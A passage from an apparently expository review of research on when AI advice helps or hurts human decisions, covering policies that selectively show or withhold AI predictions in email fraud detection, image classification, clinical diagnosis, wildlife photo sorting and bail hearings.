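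If people do learn, a policy based on their past answers becomes less accurate. Modiste is meant to detect such changes, but its design makes this slow. The published algorithm ignores the age of the similar cases it looks up, so a mistake from the first day counts as much as one from yesterday. Suppose its learned policy is to show a user the AI's answer to every quiz question. Modiste still chooses at random one time in ten, and half of those choices hide the answer, so the user works alone on about one question in 20. With four topics, the user answers a biology question alone about once every 80 questions. A user who had become good at biology could keep seeing unnecessary advice for hundreds of questions.

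Giving recent answers more weight would help, but the estimates would be noisier because they would rest on fewer answers. More frequent random choices would also help, but more decisions would get the wrong kind of support. A policy that never updates cannot detect the change, which is why Li and colleagues recommend continually collecting new data on how people respond.

Replacing the AI model can immediately make a policy out of date. In the quiz, Modiste often learned to hide the language model's answers on mathematics, where the researchers had deliberately kept its accuracy low. Current models rarely fail at elementary mathematics, so the same policy would hide mostly correct answers if it were used with one of them. Records of people working alone would still be useful because they don't depend on the AI, and engineers could measure the new model's accuracy on old cases without involving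 users. But they would need new data on how people respond to the new model's answers.

The policy can also change how people use advice. Swaroop and colleagues found signs that people develop different strategies depending on the help they saw earlier. Those who had always seen the AI's answer before giving their own used it differently from those who had seen a random mix of help. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that, without time pressure, people answered faster and over-relied more on AI answers shown up front when those answers were part of a mix than when they appeared every time.

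A policy trained on randomly varied help will show people a different mix of help from the one in its training data, and their behaviour may change in response. Engineers would then have to collect new data with the policy running, retrain it and check whether behaviour had shifted again. Alternatively, the policy can track the change in the person directly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapt the help to how much the user currently trusts the AI. They reduced over-reliance by adding forced pauses at selected moments, which gives people time to think without hiding the advice.

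## Fraudulent emails and noisy images: estimating whether advice will help

Modiste learns from each user's own results whether that user does better with help or without it. In September 2026, Giacchetta and colleagues showed how to estimate the difference in advance, for an average person, from decisions that other people have already made. A policy based on this estimate needs no trial period with each new user. It also doesn't use Noti and Chen's label, which records whether the AI was closer to the truth than the unaided person but not what people do with the advice.

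For a given case, let *r*₀ be the probability that a person gets it wrong without advice, and *r*₁ the probability that a person gets it wrong with advice. The value of disclosure is

value = *r*₀ − *r*₁.

If people misjudge 30% of a certain kind of email without advice and 22% with it, the value is 0.08, so showing the advice prevents eight errors per hundred such emails. The definition also works for other measures of error, such as squared error.

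The value of advice can be negative because people can't reliably disregard advice that doesn't help. A perfectly rational person who knew how reliable the advice was could always do so, and its value to them would never be negative. A policy for real people has to account for advice that makes their decisions worse.

### Accuracy and usefulness can point in opposite directions

Take a group of yes-or-no cases that look alike to the policy. As before, only the AI is right in a share *a* of them and only the person in a share *b*, and people accept the AI's answer at rates *h* and *f* respectively. If people change their answer only when the AI disagrees with them, then

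value = *a* × *h* − *b* × *f*.

The AI is more accurate than the person whenever *a* is larger than *b*. If people accepted right and wrong advice equally often, the value would be positive in exactly those cases, and relative accuracy would be a perfect guide to when to show advice. It can mislead when people are much better, or much worse, at accepting right advice than wrong advice. Here are two invented examples, each with 100 cases:

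| | Skilful forgeries | Blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 45 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 25 |
| Neither right | 12 | 15 |
| Right advice accepted | 3 of 18 | 12 of 15 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 of 8 | 3 of 25 |
| **AI alone** | 80 | 60 |
| **Person alone** | 70 | 70 |
| **Person with advice** | 67 | 79 |

The AI is right about the forged emails more often than the person, but when it wrongly calls one legitimate, people who were suspicious drop their doubts. Its correct warnings seem far-fetched, so people dismiss most of them. A policy based on relative accuracy would show this advice, resulting in three fewer right answers.

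The AI is less accurate than the person on the photographs, but its mistakes are absurd and easy to reject, and its correct answers make sense as soon as the person looks again. A policy based on relative accuracy would hide this advice and lose nine right answers.

### Which cases to show

Giacchetta and colleagues also allow for a budget, which caps the share of cases in which the system may show advice. A budget makes most sense when the information is expensive, like a biopsy result. An AI's answer costs almost nothing to produce, but a budget can still limit how often the system interrupts people.

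The best rule is to rank the cases by value and show advice from the top down, stopping when the budget runs out or the value falls to zero. Showing advice lowers the overall error rate by the total value of the cases shown, divided by the number of all cases, so the rule minimizes the error rate by making that total value as large as possible.

Suppose there are five equally common kinds of email, with values of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, −0.02 and −0.10. With a budget of 40%, the policy shows advice on the first two kinds, and the error rate falls by (0.20 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.06. With an unlimited budget, it adds only the third kind, and the error rate falls by 0.07 in total. Showing advice on every email would reduce the error rate by only 0.046.

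The policy only has to rank the cases correctly if the budget is tight, or identify which values are above zero if the budget is generous. Either way, it doesn't need the exact value of a case that is far from the cut-off.

### Learning from people with advice and people without

A person can judge an email for the first time only once, either with or without advice, so the value of showing advice to a particular person on a particular case can never be observed. Noti and Chen's training records came only from people without advice, so they contain no information about *r*₁. Giacchetta and colleagues need records in which some people judged each case with advice and others without. Because the comparison is between different people, the resulting policy is for an average person.

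Comparing the two groups gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Whether advice appeared had nothing to do with how likely a mistake was, beyond what the policy can see about the case. Doctors who order a scan only for patients who worry them would break this assumption, because decisions made with scans would look worse than they should.
- Every kind of case turns up both with and without advice.
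- The recorded answer is the one that the person really would give under that condition.
- A person's answer depends only on what that person sees on that case, and not on earlier advice or on what other people see.
- The people who got advice and the people who didn't come from the same population, which is also the one that will use the policy.

A randomised experiment satisfies the first two assumptions. The fourth is much harder to defend, because people's response to advice seems to depend on how often they get it, as it did in the pretrial experiment and among the self-rated experts whom Wolczynski and colleagues studied. A policy trained on data from people who always saw advice may therefore mispredict how people will respond once it starts hiding some.

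### How much harm a bad estimate can do

The policy has to work with estimated values, so it will sometimes show advice that does harm. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the policy shows advice, *e* the typical size of the error in its estimates (the root mean square over all cases), and *t* the threshold that an estimated value must reach before the policy shows the advice. Compared with never showing advice, the error rate can rise by at most

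√*s* × *e* − *t* × *s*.

If the policy shows advice on 30% of cases, its estimates are typically off by 0.1, and the threshold is zero, the limit is √0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.055. People would therefore make at most about 5.5 more errors per 100 cases than if they had seen no advice.

The harm would reach that limit only if all of the estimation error fell on the cases in which advice appears. The estimates would then be off by 0.183 on those cases and exactly right on all others, which gives 0.3 × 0.183 = 0.055. If the estimates were off by 0.1 on every case, the harm would be at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

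A higher threshold lowers the limit, because the policy then shows advice only where the estimated benefit is clear. But guaranteeing no harm in this example would require a threshold of 0.18, so the policy would show advice only where the advice is estimated to prevent at least 18 errors per hundred cases. Few policies could show much advice at that threshold.

A similar proof limits how far the policy can fall short of the best possible one. If both show advice on 30% of cases, the shortfall is at most √0.6 × 0.1 = 0.077.

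Both limits are large compared with the experiments' gains of a point or two. They also depend on the size of the estimation error, which nobody can measure directly because the true values can't be observed. The proofs are more useful for explaining when harm occurs. A policy can do worse than never advising only if it overestimates the value of advice that hurts. This is most likely when advice often hurts and the budget is large.

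### Estimating errors class by class

The obvious way to estimate the value of advice is to train one model to predict people's mistakes without it and another to predict their mistakes with it, then subtract the second prediction from the first. Giacchetta and colleagues also split each prediction by kind of case, because people make different mistakes on each. Someone might miss many fraudulent emails but rarely suspect a legitimate one, and advice might change only one of these error rates.

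For emails, their estimate of a person's chance of error is

P(fraudulent) × P(error if fraudulent) + P(legitimate) × P(error if legitimate).

Suppose people alone miss 40% of fraudulent emails like this one and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones. With advice, they miss only 20% but wrongly flag 15%. If the email has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, the chance of error is

- without advice: 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.19
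- with advice: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.165

The value is 0.025, so the policy would show the advice if the budget allowed. If the email has only a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the same error rates give 0.13 without advice and 0.155 with it. The value is then −0.025, so the policy hides the advice.

In practice, one neural network estimates how likely each class is. Two others, one for each condition, estimate how likely people are to make a mistake if a given class is correct. The same method works with more than two classes.

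### The emails and the images

The email judgements come from Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They built an AI that first checks an email for six features, such as time pressure or a request for a reply, and then classifies it as legitimate or fraudulent. It correctly classified 92.3% of 1,000 real emails, half of which were fraudulent. The researchers removed the senders' addresses and replaced names with placeholders, which took away some of the clues people normally use.

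They then asked 300 people to classify 20 emails each. Half worked alone, and half saw the AI's classification of every email, without the features. The researchers chose the advised group's emails so that the AI was wrong on four of the 20. This group saw far more bad advice than the AI would normally give, so they may have learned to distrust it.

The images are 1,200 photographs, each showing one of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or an oven, with so much visual noise added that both people and AI struggle to identify it. Here the advice is a prediction set, a short list of possible answers. The system lists every category that scores above a cut-off, which the researchers set so that the list contains the right answer about 95% of the time. Two-thirds of the lists name a single category.

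For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected answers from people who saw such lists. Different people saw lists of different lengths for the same photograph, so Giacchetta and colleagues could use the answer given by someone who saw the list their system would show. Steyvers and colleagues collected the answers of people without advice in a separate study, where each person classified 200 photographs at several noise levels.

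The fifth assumption might not hold because the two groups come from different studies, and one study might have recruited more careful people. Giacchetta and colleagues partly checked this using people in the advice study who had seen a "list" of all 16 categories, which contains no information. These people were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for people without advice on the same photographs, so the two groups were probably about equally good at the task.

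### Results on recorded answers

Giacchetta and colleagues trained the policy on most of the emails and images and tested it on the rest. For each test item, they used the recorded answer with advice if the policy would have shown the advice, and the recorded answer without advice otherwise.

| | Emails | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Never showing advice | 79% | 77% |
| Always showing advice | 76% | 85% |
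| Best result with the policy | 81% (budget 30%) | 86% (budget 90%) |

On images, advice helped a great deal, and showing it selectively added about a point. With a budget of 70%, the selective policy matched constant advice, a reduction that would be worthwhile if each piece of advice were costly.

Advice seemed to reduce accuracy on the emails. The policy did better than always or never showing advice, except when it was allowed to show advice often. Its accuracy then fell to about 78%, slightly below never showing advice, because it began to show advice whose value it had overestimated. Even with no limit, it showed advice on only about half of the emails.

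These differences are small for the size of the tests. There were 200 test emails, so three percentage points is six emails and two points is four. Two groups of equal ability would typically differ by three or four points by chance on a test of this size. The published error bars don't reflect this uncertainty, because they measure only how the results vary when the researchers retrain the policy and test it on the same items. The 81% is also the best result from the nine budgets tested. The eight-point benefit of advice on images is much less likely to be due to chance, but the extra point from the policy is two or three photographs.

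There is also direct evidence that advice from this AI can help with emails. In Bogani and colleagues' main email experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict were right 81% of the time, compared with 76% for people working alone. The AI was right on only 80% of those emails, which the researchers had picked partly for difficulty. It would be odd if the same kind of advice helped there but did harm on the 200 test emails, where the AI was more accurate. The emails were different, so both results could be true, but the harm may well be due to chance.

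If it is real, most of the lost accuracy comes from people rejecting good advice. The AI was right on about 92% of emails, and people who saw its verdict were right on 76%. So on at least 16% of emails they gave a wrong answer when the AI had the right one, and hiding advice can't correct those errors.

### Why the AI's uncertainty was a poor guide

On emails, the rule that shows advice where a classifier is most uncertain never did better than showing no advice, and its accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew.

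If people are right half the time on a hard email with or without advice, the advice has no value. Uncertainty is never negative, so the uncertainty policy always uses its whole budget, and at 100% it shows all the advice. It can rank emails, but it can't identify those where advice would do harm. This mattered less on images, where advice nearly always helped and the uncertainty policy matched the learned policy once the budget reached 80%.

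A simpler way of estimating the value of advice had the same problem. It used a single network for both conditions, with a switch for whether advice was present. The switch barely affected the network's predictions, so the estimated values were all close to zero and almost all positive, and the method showed all the advice. Separate networks that predicted errors without splitting them by class did better. On emails, they slightly beat the class-by-class method at large budgets (79% to 78%), but the class-by-class method had the highest peak on both tasks.

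Giacchetta and colleagues tested their policy against uncertainty, random choice and the two fixed rules, but not against the most important alternative, a policy that compares the person's accuracy with the AI's. The argument for estimating value instead of relative accuracy is convincing in theory, but these experiments do not show how much difference this makes.

### How well the policy picked

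The researchers also report how often the policy's choices matched the cases where advice had proved useful, meaning that people in the original data were right more often with it than without it. Their figures for the test items imply the following:

| | Share of shown advice that was useful | Share of hidden advice that would have been useful |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, budget 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Emails, budget 70% | 36% | 29% |
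| Images, budget 30% | 25% | 7% |
| Images, budget 70% | 18% | 1% |

The policy picked well on images. With the smaller budget, it showed advice on a third of the photographs and included nearly two-thirds of the useful advice. On emails, it did only a little better than picking at random. Its true performance on emails may be somewhat better than measured, because only about three people in each condition judged a typical email, which makes the record of which advice was useful unreliable. But the policy also had to learn from these records.

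The policy uses only the email or image to decide whether to show the advice. That makes sense for a biopsy, whose result nobody knows until a doctor has done it. But the system can compute an AI's answer before deciding whether to show it, so ignoring that answer wastes information. This problem was clearest when the researchers lengthened the lists of categories so that they would contain the right answer 99% of the time. About a third of the lists then named all 16 categories, which made them useless. Without a budget limit, the policy still showed 77 of the 85 useless lists in the test set. A simple check of each list's length would have caught them. With the 99% lists, no policy did better than showing every list.

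### Letting people ask for advice themselves

A simple alternative to a display policy is to let people press a button when they want help. Giacchetta and colleagues compared the two in two experiments, one with 272 people classifying emails and the other with 273 classifying images. Everyone judged 20 items. Half of the participants chose when to see advice, and the policy chose for the other half. Within each half, some participants could see advice on up to six items and others on up to 14. On emails, the policy showed advice on only five and nine items, respectively.

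The five most accurate people in each experiment won £5. Among those who chose for themselves when to get help, ties went to whoever had asked for less, which discouraged them from using up their requests unnecessarily.

| | Emails, own choice | Emails, policy | Images, own choice | Images, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| Advice followed | 96% | 85% | 93% | 91% |
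| Items with advice, low budget | 3.9 | 5 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Items with advice, high budget | 6.4 | 9 | 6.0 | 14 |

On images, people did significantly better with the policy (*p* = .025). On emails there was no significant difference.

The policy's advantage on images probably came more from showing people more advice than from choosing the right images. People with the policy saw advice on about five more photographs each, averaged over the two budgets. In the recorded data, advice raised accuracy by about eight points on an average photograph, so advice on five more should add roughly 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 right answers out of 20. That is two percentage points, most of the three-point difference. The experiment had no group that always saw advice and none that saw it on randomly chosen images, so it can't separate the effect of better choices from that of more advice. Given how helpful the lists were,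 always showing them might have worked as well as the policy or better.

People were reluctant to ask for advice. With the high budget on images, they used fewer than half of their requests, although more advice would have helped them. The tie-break rule and the prize may have contributed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people asked for AI advice substantially less often when money depended on their answers. A button for requesting advice also works badly if people don't realise that they need help.

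People also asked about different items from the ones the policy would have picked. With the low budget on emails, 31% of their requests were for emails the policy would have picked, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. On images, the figure was 40%, compared with 30% at random.

### Advice that people did not ask for

On emails, the groups differed most clearly in how often they followed the advice. People who had asked for it followed it 96% of the time, compared with 85% for people who received it unasked. The advice was right in about 94% of these cases, so rejecting it was usually a mistake. People who received it unasked also reported less trust in the AI, mainly with the low budget.

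Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value advice more when they have chosen to receive it, citing psychological research in which people prefer outcomes they brought about themselves. This may be part of the explanation, but the comparison isn't a fair test of it. People ask for help when they are unsure, which also makes them more likely to accept an answer. Many of those given unrequested advice had already made up their minds. The researchers limited the comparison to emails on the policy's list, which makes the emails comparable but doesn't remove the difference in how sure people were.

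A better experiment would let everyone ask for advice but give it at random to some people who asked and some who didn't. Researchers could then compare people who wanted advice on an email with people who didn't want it on the same email. They could also test an intermediate design, in which the policy offers advice and the person decides whether to open it. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) also distinguishes help that an AI offers from help that it provides without offering it first.

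To see how much accuracy people lost by not using the advice, Giacchetta and colleagues calculated how people with the policy would have scored if the AI's answer had replaced theirs whenever advice appeared. Their score on emails would have risen from 82% to 85%, a significant improvement, but still not significantly better than letting people choose for themselves. Their score on images would have risen from 80% to 82%, which could be due to chance.

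Replacing people's answers in this way turns selective display into delegation, because the person no longer decides those cases. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found a similar trade-off with a milder restriction. After seeing the AI's list of categories, some participants could choose any category, while others had to choose from the list. The second group was more accurate, even though they were certain to be wrong whenever the list omitted the right answer.

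The AI alone classified 92% of the original 1,000 emails correctly, about ten percentage points more than people did with either kind of help. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would therefore let the AI sort the emails. Selective display makes sense for this task only if a person has to make the decision for some other reason, or knows things that the researchers removed from the emails, such as who sent them.

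## Hospital clinicians: what happens when people are told the AI has withheld its prediction

When Giacchetta and colleagues tested their policy on recorded answers, they assumed that people who know the AI has withheld its advice decide exactly as they would without an AI. Most simulations of selective display rely on the same assumption.

A 2023 simulation based on knee scans relies heavily on this assumption. Forty clinicians looked for a torn ligament in the same 200 scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 assisted diagnoses, it corrected 833 mistakes and turned 132 right answers into wrong ones. The researchers estimated that the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them when it put the chance of a tear between about 10% and 88%, which it did for 16 of the scans. They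 then simulated a third round by replacing the assisted diagnoses of those 16 scans with the unassisted ones, which reduced total mistakes from 290 to 265.

Those 25 avoided mistakes come from 640 diagnoses (16 scans × 40 clinicians). If a notice about the missing AI diagnosis had led clinicians to get another 4% of the 640 wrong, the gain would have disappeared. The researchers also chose the range and measured its benefit on the same data, so they probably overestimated the benefit.

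*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) also simulated the clinicians, using emergency department records from two hospitals. A second program hid predictions that were very uncertain or likely to be wrong. The simulated clinicians accepted every visible warning about patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had many chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint, and 20% of visible warnings about everyone else. They ignored any prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. When the program hid a prediction, the simulation used the real clinician's recorded decision.

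When the AI was better than the clinicians, this arrangement beat the clinicians working alone. Brown and colleagues defend simulation as a cheap way to screen ideas before a trial, which seems reasonable. They add that hiding predictions from real clinicians would require more research on trust and decision-making. Their simulation can't show how clinicians react to a hidden prediction, because its clinicians respond only to predictions they can see.

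### A test with real clinicians

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, posted in August 2025 and later revised) tested the assumption in a preregistered experiment with 259 clinicians in nine American states. About three-quarters were physicians, and the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, who have shorter training.

The clinicians judged real cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath often caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some patients have two or all three, and some have none. For each patient, the clinicians saw the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the true diagnoses.

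An AI made a separate prediction for each condition, making 135 predictions for 45 patients. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 saw most of them, and the notice "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses, not a trained classifier, to choose which 28 predictions to hide. Nearly all were wrong, but the researchers deliberately included a few correct ones (about 11%) to imitate an imperfect policy. The AI was right on 91% of the other 107 predictions, which both groups could see. A real policy would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. The experiment therefore tests how people respond when a system hides mostly wrong predictions, but provides little evidence about whether a system could identify them.

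### Fewer false alarms, more missed treatments

The revised paper reports these results for the 28 affected predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working without AI.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65)* | 55% (40–69) |
| Treated without the condition | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79)* | 41% (19–68) |
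| Condition left untreated | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53)* | 42% (31–53)* |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67)* | 62% (47–74) |
| Diagnosed without the condition | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65)* | 21% (10–39) |
| Condition not diagnosed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |

Withholding the predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its unaided level, as a simulation would have predicted. Jabbour and colleagues based their sample size on this outcome. Treatment decisions improved less: wrong predictions had lowered their accuracy by 12 points, and withholding the predictions restored only 5. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance, but the study doesn't rule out a real difference.

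The kind of mistake also changed, which the accuracy figures don't show. When the AI withheld its predictions, clinicians gave unnecessary treatment about as often as they did unaided, but they left 42% of patients who had the condition untreated, compared with 31% unaided. Missed violations were also more common under the pretrial display policy, though probably for a different reason, since that policy seems to have shown mostly lower risk figures.

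The intervals are wide because the results come from 28 predictions about 23 patients, some much harder to diagnose than others. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, since the comparisons involve the same set of patients. Still, missed treatments are one of several outcomes, their rise is significant only at the 5% level, and the matching rise in missed diagnoses is not significant.

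Another weakness is that the three unaided cases always came first, so clinicians might have chosen fewer treatments later in the survey regardless of what the AI did. A group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether this happened.

The results were better for conditions where the AI showed its prediction. Clinicians' treatment accuracy on these was 76% without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% when the AI withheld its predictions for other conditions. Ma and colleagues had worried that hiding some predictions would make people sceptical of the rest, but these results show no sign of that.

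### Reading the notice as "no disease"

Clinicians may have taken the notice, "the model defers to you", to mean that the AI had found nothing. The strongest evidence is in the row for untreated conditions. If a patient has pneumonia, a wrong prediction is one that calls pneumonia unlikely. Clinicians who saw these mostly wrong predictions left 41% of the conditions untreated, and those who saw only the notice left 42% untreated. For these patients, the notice had about the same effect as a prediction that they didn't have the condition.

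The diagnoses fit this explanation too. Unaided clinicians diagnosed 61% of the conditions that were present and 28% of those that were absent. When the predictions were withheld, clinicians diagnosed 54% and 21%. Both rates were seven points lower, so clinicians diagnosed conditions less often but were about as good as unaided clinicians at telling patients with a condition from patients without it.

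The treatment figures fit less well, since unnecessary treatment did not fall below its unaided level. The scoring may partly explain this. It matched each treatment to one condition, so a doctor who gave steroids for severe pneumonia would have counted as wrongly treating COPD.

If clinicians did read the notice this way, they did so despite having been instructed on its meaning. Before they saw any AI output, they had to pick the correct meaning of a deferral from three options, and one of the wrong options was that the tool did not believe the patient had the condition.

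The inference was also backwards. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 68% of all 135 predictions but only 53.5% of the 28 that the AI could withhold. This implies that the condition in question was present in about a third of all cases but about half of those 28. A clinician who knew this should have been more likely to suspect the condition after seeing the notice.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the predictions still on the screen drew clinicians' attention. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure may feel that it accounts for the breathlessness and look less hard for pneumonia. The published averages can't show whether this or a misreading of the notice led to the extra missed treatments, but the individual responses might. If attention is the cause, the extra missed treatments should be concentrated among patients for whom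 the AI displayed another condition as likely. If clinicians took the notice to mean "no disease", they should have missed more treatments even when every visible score was low.

Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a prediction (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI). Jabbour and colleagues suggest that this may have led clinicians to think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. That could explain more errors overall, but not why clinicians missed more conditions without also diagnosing more that weren't there.

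### When the AI hides everything about a case

A similar notice helped in an earlier experiment. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* used photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of the photographs contain no animal. An AI sorts them and sends a person the ones it classifies with low confidence. At the chosen setting, a person would check about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000.

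The researchers asked 198 people to judge 80 of the photographs on which the AI had deferred. Each person saw 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The left-hand column below shows figures reported in the paper, and the right-hand column shows figures implied by its averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
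| No notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

When the prediction was hidden, accuracy was 3.5 points higher with the notice than without it. The researchers think people took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. But each person saw photographs both with and without the notice, so some may instead have relaxed when it was missing. All 80 photographs were hard, so relaxing would have lowered their scores on the ones without the notice.

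Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. When it was right, people's accuracy rose by 5.1 points, and when it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 8.7. People tended to find the same photographs hard as the AI did, so they often already agreed with its correct predictions and had less to gain from them. The harm also depended on the choice of photographs, half of which the AI had got wrong. With these effects, showing the prediction breaks even when the AI is right 63% of the time:

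0.63 × 5.1 ≈ 0.37 × 8.7.

The AI was correct on about 58% of all the photographs it deferred on, so the harm in normal use would be less than one percentage point.

The notice worked better in the wildlife task, possibly because people answered only one question about each photograph. When the AI hid its answer, no other predictions remained on the screen to distract them, whereas the clinicians saw a deferral on one condition beside scores for the others. Knowing only that the AI was unsure also gave people little reason to lean towards "animal" or "no animal".

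However, the two results may be more similar than they look. The main wildlife results measure overall accuracy on a set of photographs, half of which contained animals. If the notice made people less willing to report an animal, they would have missed more animals but raised fewer false alarms, and the two changes could have cancelled out. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy barely changed for the same reason. The wildlife researchers also doubt that their result will carry over to other tasks or to more expert people.

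### The mix of cases left to people

People may also decide differently because the cases without AI help are an unusual mix. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied learning to defer, in which the AI decides most cases and leaves the rest to a person. They trained three common methods on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the methods left 10% of all X-rays to a person, they left 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. If that class also made up 3.2% of the test images, it made up about 12% to 15% of the X-rays left to a person.

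In a test of whether an uneven mix affects people, 226 participants sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The images came from the same pool, but 10%, 50% or 90% of them were smooth, depending on the group. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 79% of the time in the 10% group, 72% in the 50% group and 62% in the 90% group. They were also more accurate on non-smooth galaxies when those were rarer.

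People seem to have expected a more even split. In the group where 90% of the images were smooth, the reported accuracies imply that people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, compared with about two-thirds if they had judged each image as well as the balanced group did. Pesenti and colleagues found that in the uneven groups, people who had given the same answer many times in a row were more likely to be wrong when they switched. The researchers compare this to students who doubt a correct answer because they have already ticked "B" five times.

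This is a smaller problem for selective display than for learning to defer. A doctor with a display policy still sees every patient, so the overall mix doesn't change. The effect would arise only if doctors treated the cases without advice as a separate group with its own expected mix. But the X-ray results suggest that the hospital study's pattern is not peculiar to its 28 predictions. When a disease is rare, an AI is often least sure about the patients who have it, so a missing prediction can be a sign that the patient has the disease.

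### Whether to announce it, and how

Hiding predictions without telling clinicians could easily make things worse in a hospital. Clinicians are used to alerts that appear only when something is wrong, so they might take a missing prediction to mean that nothing is wrong. In the wildlife experiment, people did worse without the notice than with it. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test hiding predictions without a notice, so their results don't show whether the notice itself caused clinicians to miss more treatments.

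How people interpret a notice also depends on what they know about the policy. Wolczynski and colleagues used the message "No advice available" and told participants that the AI would give recommendations when its input was judged beneficial. They first tried versions of these instructions on 360 people until readers found them clear and credible. With that explanation, a missing recommendation suggests that the person can manage alone, whereas the wildlife notice suggested a hard case. Wolczynski and colleagues treat the message and the explanation as a single intervention because what people have heard about missing advice will affect how they interpret it. Their results therefore can't show which of the two changed how people responded to later advice.

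Training might help. When the AI withheld predictions, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37% among the 78 clinicians in the hospital study who reported earlier experience with AI, but from 30% to 43% among the other 181. Treatment accuracy among those with AI experience was the same as when they worked unaided (61%), while accuracy among the others fell from 64% to 55%.

This evidence is tentative because the comparison was exploratory and the study was too small to test it. The experienced clinicians were older, more often male and more often physicians. Their role is unlikely to explain the difference, since missed treatments among physicians as a whole rose from 32% to 43%. However, the survey asked about "clinical decision support" tools, which can include simple alerts that never withhold anything. Missed diagnoses also rose by similar amounts in the two groups, five and eight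 points.

Another option is to hide all three predictions for a patient whenever one is unreliable, so that no visible prediction competes for the clinician's attention. This would probably lose more correct decisions than it gained. The 23 patients with unreliable predictions also had 41 other predictions, most of them correct. If showing those raises treatment accuracy by 7 points, as it did for visible predictions in general, hiding them loses about 41 × 0.07 = 2.9 correct decisions each time a clinician goes through the 23 patients. Restoring accuracy from 55% to 62% on the 28 decisions with unreliable predictions would gain only 28 × 0.07 = 2.0.

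It may be better to have clinicians judge all three conditions before they see any prediction, as participants did in the pretrial experiment. If the AI then withheld a prediction, clinicians would already have made a judgement that the visible scores could not have influenced. This would mean more work for every patient, though, and clinicians could still revise their judgement after seeing the notice.

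An easier change is to reword the message. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be an uneven mix. A hospital could go further and give the figure, for example that about half of the patients without a pneumonia estimate turn out to have pneumonia. That would contradict the belief that a withheld estimate means no disease, which the message "the model defers to you" leaves open. The hospital would have to calculate the figure from its own records and update it whenever the AI or the display policy changed.

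## Bail judges: evidence from real courts

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk assessment improves judges' decisions in real cases. Judges decide about people standing in front of them, and they may face public criticism if someone they release commits a crime. The clinicians in the hospital study and the online workers in the pretrial experiments made decisions that did not affect real patients or defendants.

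From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county gave the judge a printed risk assessment in about half of its first bail hearings, those with even case numbers, and withheld it in the rest (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for age and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a raised risk of arrest for violence. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge then chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release.

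### A small change in decisions, none in accuracy

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the trial. It looked at whether people missed court, were arrested for a new crime or were arrested for a violent one. Its main results concern arrests for a new crime, which occurred in 25% of cases. It counts a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who was then arrested for a new crime, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested for one if released on a signature bond.

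The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% when it was on the printout. The share of people who got cash bail was almost the same (25.2% and 25.6%), so the printout slightly changed who got it. The error rate did not change, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants.

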